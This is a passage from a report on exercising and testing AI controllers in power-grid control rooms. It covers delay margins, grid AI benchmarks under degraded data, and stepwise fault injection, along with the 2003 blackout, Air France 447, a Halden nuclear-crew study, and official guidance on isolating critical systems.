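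greatest tolerable delay = phase margin (radians) ÷ crossover frequency (radians per second)

With a phase margin of 60 degrees (about 1.05 radians) and a crossover frequency of 0.5 radians per second, the delay margin is about 2.1 seconds. Equivalently, an oscillation at 0.5 radians per second takes 12.6 seconds per cycle, and 60 degrees is a sixth of a cycle, or about 2.1 seconds.

At 2.1 seconds of added delay the oscillation never dies away, so a sensible limit would be well below that. The limit covers all the delay that engineers left out when they calculated the margin, including the network, the AI's computing time and the wait for the next update. A controller that holds each command for four seconds adds about two seconds on average, which would use up almost all of the 2.1 seconds. Slower processes tolerate more delay. With a crossover frequency of 0.005 radians per second, the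 same phase margin allows three and a half minutes.

The formula assumes a linear system, in which doubling the disturbance doubles the response. The formula suits many conventional controllers, but a neural network may not respond linearly. *CALF* notes that theorists have worked out how much delay and message loss linear systems can tolerate, but have no similar guarantees for deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns to control something by trial and error. For an AI controller trained this way, the formula is at best a guide to which delays to try in a simulator.

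### Tests of grid AI with poor data

*FLARE* (Subrahmanyam and Choudhary, 2026) tested five language models on restoring power after a fault on a feeder, a local line that supplies customers. In each of 800 simulated cases, protection equipment has already cut off the damaged section, and the model chooses which switches to operate so that other lines can supply the customers who lost power. It can also request more readings or send a crew to inspect a location, which takes 45 minutes. Each model was tested on every case with five different versions of the data.

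The score, called normalised regret, compares the cost of the model's decisions with two alternatives:

regret = (model's cost − cost of best plan found) ÷ (cost of doing nothing − cost of best plan found)

Plans are compared by how much electricity customers go without, with extra weight for businesses and industry. A regret of 0 means a plan matches the best one, and a regret of 1 means it is no better than doing nothing.

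| Data | Share of grid points with readings | False reports in customer-call data | Stated age of readings | Average regret, best to worst model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100% | 0% | 0 min | 0.060–0.102 |
| Sparse | 35% | 5% | 5 min | 0.084–0.139 |
| Noisy | 35% | 20% | 10 min | 0.089–0.161 |
| Stale | 35% | 20% | 45 min | 0.088–0.164 |
| Conflicting | 25% | 30% | 30 min | 0.089–0.172 |

Missing readings appear to have caused most of the increase in regret between clean and conflicting data. For every model, more than half of that increase had already appeared with sparse data, which contained relatively few errors. Regret also had causes other than bad data. When Subrahmanyam and Choudhary gave the models the true state of the grid, regret fell for three of them and rose for the other two.

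The stale setting is of limited use for testing how an AI copes with old data, because the readings were current and only labelled as 45 minutes old. Error rates and coverage were the same as in the noisy setting, and regret was nearly the same. A model could have ignored the label without doing worse. To test for that ability, exercise staff have to replay old values, with their original timestamps in some runs and fresh ones in others.

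Some decisions were also much worse than the averages suggest. At least half of each model's attempts matched the best plan, but in the worst 5 per cent regret was 0.81 or higher, even for the best model. With noisy data, a simple rule and an idealised version of conventional restoration software scored 0.060 and 0.054, against 0.089 for the best language model. All five language models were small and released in 2024 or early 2025, so stronger ones may do better, but control rooms usually have some other method they can use in place of AI advice.

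A separate safety check blocked 15,706 of the models' proposed actions, 96.4 per cent of which would have broken a physical limit. But the check used the simulator's true state of the grid, which no real control room has access to. A safety check that uses the same stale data as the AI may approve the AI's mistakes.

A specialised controller did better in a narrower task. In *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids*, Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues (2026) simulated a year of future demand on the layout of a real German grid, with readings from only 10 per cent of its connection points. One model estimates whether the grid is breaking a limit. If so, another reduces solar output, car charging or heat-pump use. With an accurate model of the grid, the controller reduced the total size of the violations by 98.9 per cent, and adding measurement noise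 made almost no difference. Random errors in the assumed line properties, typically around 5 per cent, did more harm, but the controller still removed most violations.

This result is encouraging for noise but is weak evidence about freezing or drift. The added noise averaged zero, so its errors tended to cancel, whereas a drifting sensor is wrong in the same direction every time. If a reading froze at a normal value, the model that looks for violations might find none, in which case the model that corrects them would never start.

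There is less evidence on delay in grids, so planners have to rely on studies from other fields. *Robust Remote Reinforcement Learning over Unreliable Communication Channels using Homomorphic State Encoding* (2025) compared control agents under delays, some based on measurements of 5G equipment. A standard agent coped poorly with missing updates, while one designed for unreliable links kept working when several in a row were missing. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) describes varying the delays and lost messages during training as a common remedy. If a supplier has done this, an exercise should include delays longer than any used in training.

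A warning before the AI makes a mistake would be even better. The open-source work of AI4REALNET (2026), a European project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic, includes a method for predicting when AI agents will fail. Such a tool could help operators withdraw an AI in time. But if it uses the same data as the AI, exercise staff should degrade its data too and check whether it still gives a warning.

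### Increasing the fault in steps

A company can use a simulator to find out how bad its own data can get before the AI's advice is worse than none. It cannot learn this from other grids' results. The exercise staff make a fault worse in steps, for example by delaying the flow reading by one, two, five and then ten minutes. At each step, they run the same scenario with and without the AI's advice. The operators' displays need the same delay in both runs. Otherwise, the exercise would unfairly compare an AI using old data with a crew using fresh data.

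Suppose that with a two-minute delay, the line spends two minutes of each hour above its limit when operators have the AI's advice and four minutes when they do not. With a five-minute delay, it spends seven minutes above the limit with the advice and five without it. The advice becomes harmful at some delay between two and five minutes, and a few more runs at three and four minutes would narrow the range. The results would give the company a basis for the fallback thresholds that CISA and its partners ask owners to set.

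The alarm should sound before the data reach that point, because the fault may get worse while people respond. The grid company's shift needed 13 minutes to withdraw the AI after detecting the frozen reading. A delay that grew by one minute every ten minutes would grow by another 1.3 minutes in that time.

Each step needs more runs than planners might expect. If the advice is disastrous one time in twenty, ten runs have a 60 per cent chance of including no disastrous advice. The staff can run the AI alone hundreds of times overnight and use the crews only for the steps where the results are close. They should also vary the order of the steps, since a crew that always meets the worst delay last will already have had a lot of practice.

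Running separate steps shows how much harm a fault does. To test whether people notice the fault, staff should increase it gradually within a single run without telling the crew. When data is lost suddenly, operators can compare what they saw before and after, and the jump may trigger an alarm. During a gradual change, no single movement looks odd. The AI's recommendations may also shift gradually, and operators may get used to them.

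A crew's detection time depends on how fast the error grows as well as on how observant the crew is. A crew that notices a drifting reading once it is 12 MW wrong will take six minutes if the error grows by 2 MW a minute and 24 minutes if it grows by 0.5 MW a minute. Evaluators should record the size of the error at detection as well as the time. Withdrawal time has a similar problem because the clock starts while the error is still harmless. It would help to record separately how long the AI kept its authority after its advice became worse than no advice.

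### The silent alarms of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, lost its control-room alarms and then three major power lines. The failure spread into a blackout across much of the northeastern United States and Ontario. FirstEnergy did not use AI, but its alarm software did a similar job to the alarm tool Choi presents. The timeline comes from *August 14th Blackout*, the official investigation by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force.

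| Time | Event | What FirstEnergy's operators knew |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrives, and the alarm software stalls soon afterwards | They do not realise that the alarms have stopped |
| 14:27 | The Star–South Canton line trips and reconnects | A neighbouring company calls at 14:32, but they have no alarm and do not pursue it |
| 14:41–14:54 | The main alarm server fails, then its backup | The computers page IT staff, who do not tell the operators |
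| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line touches a tree and trips | They do not notice |
| 15:08 | IT staff restart the main server, but the alarms remain frozen | Nobody checks with them that the alarms work |
| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line touches a tree and trips | They see falling voltages but do not know why |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton trips for the last time | At 15:42, an operator tells IT staff that nothing seems to be updating |
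| 16:06 | The Sammis–Star line trips and the cascade begins | By now they know the system is in trouble but have not declared an emergency |

Nobody in the control room recognised that the computers were at fault until 88 minutes after the last valid alarm, which left almost no time to act. The investigators concluded that by about 15:46 only disconnecting at least 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the blackout, and that it may already have been too late even for that.

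Most of the measurements that the control system collected and sent to neighbouring organisations remained valid, so checks on their age or range would have found little wrong. The fault was in the software that turned measurements into alarms, and FirstEnergy had no alarm for a failure of the alarm system itself. Its operators took the lack of alarms as evidence that nothing was wrong. When the neighbouring company called again at 15:19 to confirm that the line had tripped, an operator replied that he had received no alarms and saw no problem.

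With both servers down, the pens on the control room's paper charts kept drawing the last valid measurement as a flat line. The investigators found no sign that any operator noticed. Screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds took up to 59 seconds to update.

A basic heartbeat would not have been enough. The servers reported their own failures, but only to IT staff. After the restart, diagnostics showed every expected process running, even though the alarms were still frozen. A better check would send a test alarm through the whole system and confirm that it appeared on an operator's screen. The same check would suit an AI that sorts alarms, because an empty list can mean either a quiet grid or a stalled program.

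The Midwest ISO oversaw the reliability of the region's grid. At 12:15, its state estimator could not match the measurements to its model because the model included a line that was out of service. An analyst corrected this and had good results by 13:07. But he had turned off the trigger that ran the software every five minutes, and he forgot to turn it back on before going to lunch. Staff discovered the mistake at about 14:40. An alarm on the age of the last result could have alerted them more than an hour earlier. Another line with the wrong status then kept the estimator from working, and it returned to full automatic operation only at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade.

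The state estimator's failure was visible because it produced no usable answer. Another Midwest ISO tool, which monitored important groups of lines, still had Harding–Chamberlin in its model after the line tripped. It kept producing results and failed to predict the overload that losing Hanna–Juniper would cause. An AI that returns an answer for every input is more likely to fail like this tool than like the state estimator. The case also fits the finding by Hoppe and colleagues that an inaccurate grid model can do more harm than noisy readings.

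NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) rejects the explanation that the alarm processor caused the blackout and blames the decisions and failures of people and organisations. The details of the afternoon largely support this. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that FirstEnergy's operators had no simulator training in emergencies and little practice in identifying bad data. They received useful clues in many telephone calls but rarely shared them with one another. The control room also lacked the large wall map of the grid that many others had. Another crew might have noticed the trouble sooner. Still, a warning that the alarms had failed would have made the operators' work much easier.

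A simulator exercise could recreate most of this. The staff would leave the readings live, stall the alarm-sorting AI so that its list stayed empty, and phone the crew with reports of lines tripping. The evaluator would count the calls made before someone checked the raw readings, and note whether that person told the rest of the room.

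## Conflicting sensors and plausible false readings

FirstEnergy's operators lacked information, but operators can also face conflicting information when several instruments measure the same thing and disagree. Software usually resolves the disagreement before anyone sees it, by averaging the readings or discarding the outlier. This works well when only one instrument is wrong. If two fail in the same way, the software may discard the correct reading, and an AI that receives only the result has no sign that the instruments disagreed.

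A simulator experiment with nuclear crews and the crash of an airliner, both well documented, show how people handle such conflicts. Neither involved AI, so they are better evidence about operators than about what an AI would show them.

### How software chooses between readings

Suppose three sensors measure the pressure in a pipe, and the true value is about 100. In the first case one sensor is faulty, and in the second two sensors share a fault.

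| Rule | Readings of 100, 101 and 140 | Readings of 100, 139 and 140 |
|---|---|---|
| Average all three | 113.7 | 126.3 |
| Take the median (the middle value) | 101 | 139 |
| Discard the outlier and average the rest | 100.5 | 139.5 |
| Shut down if two out of three exceed 130 | One vote, so no shutdown | Two votes, so an unnecessary shutdown |

A single faulty sensor always shifts the average towards its own reading. The median is more robust, because it would still be 101 even if the faulty sensor read 1,400. But when two sensors share a fault, the median shifts with them, and in this example it is further from the true value than the average is. Discarding the outlier is even worse, because the outlier is now the only correct reading.

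Two-out-of-three voting suits yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to shut down a process. One faulty sensor can't cause or prevent a shutdown, but two can. The more dangerous case is the reverse of the one in the table. The pressure really is 140, but two sensors are stuck at 100, so the process doesn't shut down.

When a single cause makes several sensors wrong at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure. The sensors may be the same model, for example, or the same technician may have calibrated them all wrongly. If each of three sensors is wrong 1 per cent of the time and the faults are independent, at least two will be wrong together about once in 3,400 checks. If a tenth of each sensor's faults come from something that affects all three, this will happen more than once in 1,000 checks. A fourth identical sensor would do little to protect against those shared faults.

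Real systems often combine the rules. The *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigators BEA, describes how the flight-control computers of an Airbus A330 handle three airspeeds. The computers normally use the median. If one speed strays too far from the other two, they reject it and average the remaining pair. If those two then disagree too much, the computers reject them as well and change to a mode with fewer automatic protections. They also change mode if the chosen speed falls by more than 30 knots in one second. This last rule can catch a sudden fault shared by two sensors, but it would miss two sensors that drifted together.

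When only two readings are left, software can detect that they disagree but cannot determine which is right. If it stops using both, as the Airbus software does, the crew at least learns that there is a problem.

### Checking readings against physics

Comparing readings with a physical model can catch faults that voting misses, because the model uses other measurements. For example, in a substation with one incoming and two outgoing power lines, the incoming flow must equal the sum of the outgoing flows, apart from small losses. If 480 MW comes in and 300 MW and 180 MW go out, but both meters on the incoming line share a fault and read 400 MW, a vote would accept that reading because the meters agree. A check on the balance would find the 80 MW discrepancy and raise an alarm.

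Engineers call this mismatch the residual. A large residual shows that something is wrong but not what, since the incoming reading could be too low or the outgoing ones too high. One more measurement, perhaps from the far end of the incoming line, would show which. The check also needs a tolerance, because no meter is perfect. If the tolerance is 10 MW, the check will not detect smaller errors.

A consistency check can reject readings that no real grid could produce. But a grid can be in many states, each with its own set of consistent readings. If false readings fit a state the grid is not in, the residual will be small and the check will accept them, whether they come from an accidental fault or deliberate tampering. Tightening the tolerance would not help much and would produce more false alarms. The remedy is a measurement from outside the set, preferably taken by a different kind of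 instrument and sent to the operator by a different route.

The model can be wrong too, as the Midwest ISO's was on the day of the 2003 blackout. When a check fails, operators should therefore investigate rather than assume that the sensors are at fault.

### What an AI adds

An operator who used to see three flow readings may now see a single line of advice, such as "reduce wind output by 20 MW", which can hide a disagreement between the readings. Software may have settled the disagreement before the data reached the AI, or the AI may have weighed all three readings itself.

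The second arrangement is harder to examine. An engineer can work out in advance that a median rule will turn 100, 139 and 140 into 139. A neural network has learned its weighting from past data, in which the sensors probably agreed most of the time, so an engineer can only find out how it handles a conflict by testing one. A displayed confidence figure may not help, because two false readings that support each other can look more like normal data than one true reading that contradicts them. Confidence could therefore rise as the AI's estimate becomes less accurate. These are inferences from how such models work, and a company would have to test its own model.

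AI could also make conflicts easier to find, because it can compare hundreds of readings that no operator has time to look at. How much this helps operators depends largely on the display. The supplier could show the range of the raw readings beside each recommendation and mark any reading the software has rejected. An exercise could then test whether operators look at this information.

### Nuclear crews without their radiation readings

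A simulator experiment in Halden, Norway, shows how much a missing clue can slow down well-trained people. It was designed to test methods of human reliability analysis (HRA), which predict how likely people are to make mistakes, against the performance of real crews. *International HRA Empirical Study* (Lois, Dang and colleagues, 2009) describes how 14 crews of three licensed operators dealt with the same accident in a plain version and a masked one. The crews' own plant had conventional panels, so they first trained for about eight hours on the simulator and its screens. The researchers ordered the scenarios to limit the effect of practice.

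The accident was a broken tube in a steam generator, where hot water from the reactor turns a separate supply of water into steam. Radioactive water leaked through the tube into the steam side. The crew had to work out which of three generators was leaking and isolate it by closing its valves and stopping its water supply.

In the plain version of the tube-rupture scenario, radiation alarms sound almost at once and the water level in the leaking steam generator starts to rise. The masked version begins with a large steam-line break at nearly the same moment as the tube rupture. The reactor shuts down and the main steam valves close automatically, as operators would expect after a steam-line break. The remaining radiation readings on the steam side then fail without the crew's knowledge, but the crew can still see the water level rising.

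| | Plain version | Masked version |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit for isolating the generator | 20 min | 25 min |
| Fastest and slowest crews | 10 and 21 min | 20 and 45 min |
| Median | 15 min | About 26 min |
| Crews that missed the limit | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Average time from starting the emergency procedure to entering the tube-rupture procedure | 7 min | Almost 21 min |
| Average time for the isolation itself | 5 min | 6 min |

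Nearly all the delay was in diagnosis. Once the crews knew what had happened, they carried out the isolation almost as quickly as before.

In the plain version, all 14 crews moved to the tube-rupture procedure at a step that told them to check for radiation. In the masked version, that step did not get most crews to the tube-rupture procedure. Most eventually identified the rupture from the water level, often without a specific procedural instruction. Only two crews changed procedure because of radiation readings, and one of them was the slowest crew.

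The crews also had a good reason to distrust the lack of a radiation signal. With the steam valves closed, radiation from the leak could not reach the sensors in the steam lines. Lois and colleagues found that most of the crews, and perhaps all of them, did not consider this. They took the lack of a signal as evidence that there was no leak, much as FirstEnergy's operators had taken the silence of their alarms as evidence that nothing was wrong.

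Some crews saw the conflicting evidence and explained it away. One crew attributed the rising level to a fault in the water supply and sent someone to look for a leak there. In another, the supervisor and the reactor operator favoured different procedures, and the discussion dragged on because nobody could explain a rising level without radiation. In a third, the supervisor ordered the right procedure only after about half an hour of the simulation, and the reactor operator was still hesitant because there was no radiation.

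A crew's result in the plain version was a poor guide to its result in the masked one. The only crew to miss the limit in the plain version met it in the masked version. Another took 14 minutes in the plain version and 45 in the masked one. A company that tests only on obvious faults could easily misjudge which crews need help.

The experiment cannot show how much of the delay came from the missing radiation readings, because the masked version also had the steam-line break. The time limits reflected what trainers expected, and missing one did not mean the reactor would have been damaged. But these crews practised tube ruptures in a simulator about twice a year, and operators who have rarely seen their AI fail would probably find a masked fault harder.

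### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying on autopilot over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, with 228 people on board. It had three Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that measure air pressure so that computers can calculate airspeed. Each probe supplied a separate system, but all three passed through the same cloud. BEA concluded that ice crystals had probably blocked the probes.

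The first two airspeeds had dropped by 2:10:05, and the third fell two seconds later. For a moment, two wrong readings outnumbered one right one, as in the example of 100, 139 and 140. The autopilot disconnected, then the automatic thrust control did too, and the computers switched to the mode with fewer protections. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60.

Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, one of the two co-pilots said that they had lost the speeds. The airline's procedure for unreliable airspeed gave settings for pitch (nose angle) and thrust that would keep the aircraft level without a speed reading, but the crew never connected the problem with that procedure. The pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and stalled, meaning that its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the sea four minutes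 and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

The left-hand speed was initially wrong for 29 seconds, and all three displayed speeds agreed again about a minute after the autopilot disconnected. When BEA simulated roughly the first 50 seconds without the pilot's inputs, the aircraft gradually rolled left, but its pitch and altitude changed little. The faulty readings started the emergency, but the crash was mostly due to how the crew responded to them.

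Some of the aircraft's other aids depended on the same readings. The stall warning's threshold varied with speed, so the false low speeds probably cut the warning short in the first few seconds. Later, the airflow over the aircraft was so abnormal that the computers treated the measurements as invalid, and the warning stopped while the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, some readings became valid again and the warning came back.

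The flight director, which draws two crossbars on the display to show the pilot where to steer, is the closest thing in the cockpit to an advisory AI. The crossbars vanished when the airspeed readings conflicted, but the crew had not switched them off, so they returned automatically whenever two readings agreed. For most of the 54 seconds that the stall warning sounded continuously, the flight director was set to a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. When advice disappears and then returns without explanation, it can easily seem that the problem has been solved.

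BEA also studied 13 other cases of unreliable airspeed on Airbus A330s and A340s. The autopilot disconnected in every case, and every aircraft stayed within its safe limits, although there was no sign that any crew had applied the procedure. In seven cases the crew re-engaged an autopilot during the event, and in two of these, two airspeed readings agreed but were both wrong. A rule that makes automation available again when readings agree can therefore do so too early. A control room that restores its AI when two sensors match would run the same risk.

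The cockpit evidence applies only partly to control rooms. The autopilot disconnected itself and sounded an alarm, so the accident cannot show how long operators would take to notice a faulty AI that keeps running, or to withdraw its authority. A pilot also has to take over within seconds, while a water works can often hold its last set-points for a while and send a technician to read a gauge. An autopilot follows fixed rules, so its behaviour with conflicting inputs is easier to predict than that of a trained model. The lesson that transfers best is that instruments, warnings and advice that look separate may all depend on the same few sensors.

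### Setting the AI against an independent instrument

Before planners write an inject, they need to find an instrument that really is independent. In 1996, the crew of an Aeroperu Boeing 757 took off with tape over the sensors that measure outside air pressure, which made their altitude and speed readings false. They asked the air traffic controller for their altitude and relied on the answer, but BEA explains that the controller's figure came from the aircraft itself, so it was false too. The aircraft hit the sea, although its radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio waves off the surface below, could have helped the crew.

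The grid company from the earlier exercise could make the same mistake if its operators checked the AI against a wall display that used the same data as the AI. Planners should trace each reading back to its sensor. Here they choose a meter at the far end of the line that the AI does not use, and a substation engineer can read it out over the telephone. The line's limit is 500 MW.

| Run | True flow | Three readings that reach the AI | Flow the AI displays | Far-end meter | Sound response |
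|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 470 MW | 470, 471, 410 | 470 | 470 | Leave the AI in control and report the bad sensor |
| 2 | 510 MW | 510, 451, 450 | 451 | 510 | Withdraw the AI and reduce the flow |
| 3 | 510 MW | 450, 451, 450 | 450 | 510 | Withdraw the AI and reduce the flow |
| 4 | 450 MW | 450, 451, 450 | 450 | 510 | Reduce the flow as a precaution and find another reading |

In run 2, a careful operator could spot the conflict in the raw data, but in run 3 the readings all agree, so the operator has to look elsewhere. Run 4 is included because the independent instrument can also be wrong, and operators should not learn to assume that the AI is wrong whenever the two disagree. After one telephone call, runs 3 and 4 look identical from the control room. The planners should not count withdrawing the AI in run 4 as a mistake if the crew then seeks a further reading and restores the AI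 once it has resolved the disagreement.

Nobody should volunteer the far-end reading at the start, since the exercise is meant to find out whether the operators ask for it. The evaluator can place each crew in one of four groups:

- it did not look for another reading;
- it looked, but at a display that used the same data as the AI;
- it got an independent reading and explained it away;
- it got an independent reading and acted on it.

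Telephone recordings and screen logs should provide most of the evidence of whether crews checked the reading, along with the time from the start of the conflict to the first attempt to check. The planners should keep this result separate from withdrawal time. If ten crews withdraw the AI in run 2 but only four ring the substation, the other six may have acted on a hunch, which could be wrong next time. The official advice to teach staff to check the AI against other sensors is sensible, but training records alone would not show whether they do so.

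Crews in the second and third groups need different help. Those that looked at the wrong display need to know where the data come from. Those that explained away an accurate reading, as some of the Halden crews did with the water level, need practice in asking what else would have to be true if their explanation were right. For example, if a fault in the water supply is raising the level, stopping the supply should stop the rise.

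A later part of the Halden scenario suggests a way to measure the effect of a misleading display. The NRC's second volume on the study describes a relief valve that stays partly open after the crew tries to close it. The indicator shows "closed" to half the crews and "open" to the other half, though the leak is the same. Both groups can find evidence of the leak without the indicator, because the reactor's pressure does not rise as it should and the temperature and level keep climbing in the tank that collects the leak.

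The grid company could copy this design for run 3. The AI would show half the crews its confident estimate of 450 MW and show the other half a message that it had no reliable estimate. The true flow and the far-end meter would be the same for everyone, so if the company assigned enough crews at random, the difference between the two groups in the time they took to ring the substation would show how much the confident estimate had delayed them.

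## Cutting the control room off from outside networks

In the runs with conflicting sensors, operators could always check the AI by telephoning a substation. An exercise that cuts the outside networks may remove that telephone line, the AI and much of its data at once. Companies may also cut these links deliberately, because isolation can stop an attacker from reaching the equipment.

The evidence comes from official advice on isolation and from exercises in which teams restored a small, real grid while others attacked its computers. Neither covers AI that advises operators or controls equipment, so the effects of isolation on such AI are largely inferred.

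### What an AI loses

A control-room AI may depend on computers elsewhere, such as a supplier's data centre where its model runs. Even a model on the premises may need an outside server to check a password or supply the time. CISA advises planning for dependencies such as licensing servers, according to Owl Cyber Defense, a security supplier. The effects below follow from how networked software usually works, though the details depend on each company's settings and contracts.

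| What the AI loses | Likely effect | When it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Remote model hosting | No new answers, though the last one may stay on the screen | At once |
| Identity and name services | Running programs carry on, but staff cannot log in and servers cannot find one another | At the next login, or when a stored address expires |
| Time synchronisation | Clocks drift apart, which spoils logs and checks on the age of readings | Over days or weeks |
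| Licence server | The software stops or loses features | After any grace period in the contract |
| Vendor support | None until something breaks | At the next fault |
| Weather and market data | The AI goes on using the last forecast and prices | Gradually, as conditions change |
| Telemetry from peers, such as neighbouring grids | The AI treats the neighbour's grid as unchanged | When the neighbour's flows change |

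An AI that stops is inconvenient but fairly safe, if the screen clearly shows that it has stopped and staff have a fallback. An AI that keeps running on incomplete information is harder to handle. Suppose the grid company's AI runs on the premises and uses the company's own meters, a wind forecast from a weather service and flow readings from a neighbouring grid. After the cut, the meters still work, so the AI can keep correcting the flow on the busy line. The display may look the same as before, but the AI can no longer anticipate a rise that begins on the neighbour's side, and its wind forecast gets older every hour.

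An hour-old forecast is still useful, so switching this AI off immediately would probably be a mistake. The company could instead give each outside input an expiry time, after which the AI only gives advice or switches to a simpler model that does not need that input. The stepwise tests for delayed data would help set those times.

A link can also fail in only one direction. If plant data no longer reaches a remote AI but the AI's replies still arrive, operators will keep receiving new advice based on old readings.

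Short exercises miss problems that develop slowly. An ordinary computer clock may gain or lose a second or two a day, which nobody would notice in a two-hour test, and a login may last a whole shift. Restarting the AI during isolation exposes some of these problems early, because it has to log in, find its servers and check its licence again. Planners should try the restart on a spare copy first.

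### The CI Fortify advice

The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify*, published on 28 July 2026, is a detailed guide to isolating vital OT. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on isolating vital systems* lists the other agencies behind the guide as the cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, CISA and the FBI. CISA's planning assumption, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, is that in a conflict telecommunications, internet, vendors and upstream services will be unreliable, and attackers will already have some access to the OT network.

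The agencies start with the smallest set of systems that can deliver the service. Operators then identify their most important customers, such as hospitals or military bases, and set a delivery target in megawatts or gallons of water a day. This target is close to a minimum service level. Operators also group systems by how critical and exposed they are, so that each group can have its own boundary.

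Next, they map every connection across those boundaries, including links to office systems, vendors, cloud services and other utilities. For each link, they record who owns it, what information it carries and how long the service can do without it. The guide does not mention AI, so a company that uses AI should also record which AI functions depend on each link.

The agencies distinguish physical separation, where vital systems share no active equipment with other networks, from isolation, which is the ability to disconnect those systems and keep operating. Full physical isolation is impossible without physical separation. Common obstacles include shared storage, shared backup services and office servers that also handle logins or clock synchronization for OT. For example, if the AI runs on the same physical machine as office software, staff cannot physically disconnect the two until they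 have moved one to another machine.

The guide illustrates isolation in stages with a plan for a fictitious electricity transmission company. The first two columns below summarise the plan's five stages, and the third applies them to the grid company's AI.

| Stage | What staff cut | What the AI might lose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remote workers' access to OT | Adjustments by the supplier's engineers |
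| 2 | Remote access to OT from the company's own premises | Adjustments by the company's analysts |
| 3 | All links between OT and non-OT systems | Cloud-hosted models, weather and market data, and office-run login and time services |
| 4 | Lower-priority links to peers' OT | Readings from some neighbouring lines |
| 5 | All remaining links to OT and vital systems | The other readings from neighbours, and electronic instructions from the system operator |

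Early stages close off some of an attacker's routes while disrupting little ordinary business. The agencies insist that a staged plan end in total isolation, and that companies define the trigger for each stage in advance and tie it to their incident-response plan. They give no sample triggers, but the grid company might begin stage 1 after a warning of attacks on similar companies, stage 3 after finding malicious software in its offices, and stage 5 after an unexplained command in a substation. It would list each trigger with the name of whoever can approve that stage.

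The company also has to decide whether the AI belongs inside the boundary. The agencies define vital systems as the minimum needed to deliver the service. If the company can keep its customers connected without the AI, the AI is not vital, and complete isolation should cut it off from the wind farms. Isolation would then withdraw the AI's authority automatically, so operators would need to be ready to take over before anyone began the stage that disconnects it. Keeping the AI inside the boundary avoids this only if the company can also bring in everything the AI needs to run.

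The agencies recommend regularly testing the isolation of all vital systems, because testing only one or a few may not reveal every dependency. They do not explain how a dependency could be missed, but clocks provide an example. Suppose the SCADA server and the AI server both get the time from the office network, and each uses the other as a backup. If staff isolate only SCADA, it takes the time from the AI server, which still has its office connection. If they isolate only the AI server, it takes the time from SCADA. Both tests succeed, but when staff isolate both servers at once, neither has a reliable time source.

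### Disconnecting stage by stage

The grid company could turn the five stages into an exercise, first on a test network and then on the real one during a quiet period. Before the first real cut, operators should limit the AI to advice and log the commands it would have sent, so that an unexpected failure cannot change the wind farms' output. The company should still use the simulator to time how quickly the shift withdraws control from the AI.

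At each stage, an evaluator checks each AI function separately, since the flow forecast may fail while the alarm sorting still works. A function that stops with a clear message needs only a fallback. One that keeps running and labels its missing inputs may still be useful. The company should worry most about a function that keeps running without showing that inputs are missing, because operators would have little reason to question it.

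Stage 3 removes so many services at once that the cause of a failure may be unclear. On the test network, staff can cut the weather feed, the login service and the time source one at a time, restoring each before cutting the next. They should then repeat the stage with everything cut together, for the reason the clock example illustrates.

Staff also need to check that the control room is actually isolated. The agencies recommend inspecting routing tables (the lists that network equipment uses to decide where to send data) and regularly testing whether either side can still reach the other. Otherwise, a forgotten mobile connection at a substation could leave a way in. Staff can also ask a cloud-hosted AI adviser a new question after stage 3. If it answers, a connection must still exist. The question has to be new because the answer to an old one could come from local storage.

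During a longer test, people will want to give the AI fresh data, perhaps by bringing in weather forecasts on a memory stick. The agencies warn that isolated sites rely more on such removable media, and that the machines that scan the media for malware may stop receiving updates. An exercise plan should specify who may bring data in and how they check it.

Evaluators should record when staff restore the links, when the AI has current data from every source, and when the shift returns control to it. Suppose staff restore the links at 14:00, the AI has current data at 14:20, and the shift returns control at 16:00, after comparing the AI's advice with their own decisions. A network engineer might report that reconnection took a few minutes, but the operators waited two hours before they could trust the AI with control. Evaluators should also record any time that staff spend checking for malicious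 software before they restore the links.

Soon after the links return, stored readings may arrive all at once with fresh timestamps, so the AI may treat hours-old values as current. Updates that built up during isolation may also install automatically, leaving staff with a different version of the AI from the one they tested. Holding back automatic updates until the old version is working again would make any fault easier to trace. But the agencies list missed security patches as a risk of isolation, so the delay should be short.

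### Restoring a grid on Plum Island

The most demanding public exercises in working without trusted networks were part of RADICS, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021) describes seven exercises between 2017 and 2020 in which engineers practised a black start, restarting a dead grid without outside power. A small generator energises one substation, which helps to energise the next, along a route called a crank path. DARPA originally wanted automated systems that would help engineers restore power within seven days of an attack too severe for power companies to handle themselves.

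The first two exercises were in laboratories, and the programme then moved to Plum Island, a government-owned island off Long Island, New York. Tim Yardley of the University of Illinois, who led construction of the test grid, says in *Illinois Principal Research Scientist examines power grid restoration* (Roehrs, 2020) that one reason for using real equipment was that some of the new tools rested on assumptions that probably would not hold in a real emergency.

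The fourth exercise, in November 2018, is the best documented. More than 100 people took part over seven days. Sobczak, who watched part of it, reports in *Grid planners put ‘black start’ technology to the test* (2018) that the scenario began a month into a blackout, when backup batteries at power plants and substations had run out. Utility staff ran two fictional power companies, each with its own control centre, on live 13.2-kilovolt lines. They had to keep power flowing to one building that was, in the scenario, vital to national defence, while a red team playing the attackers tried to stop them.

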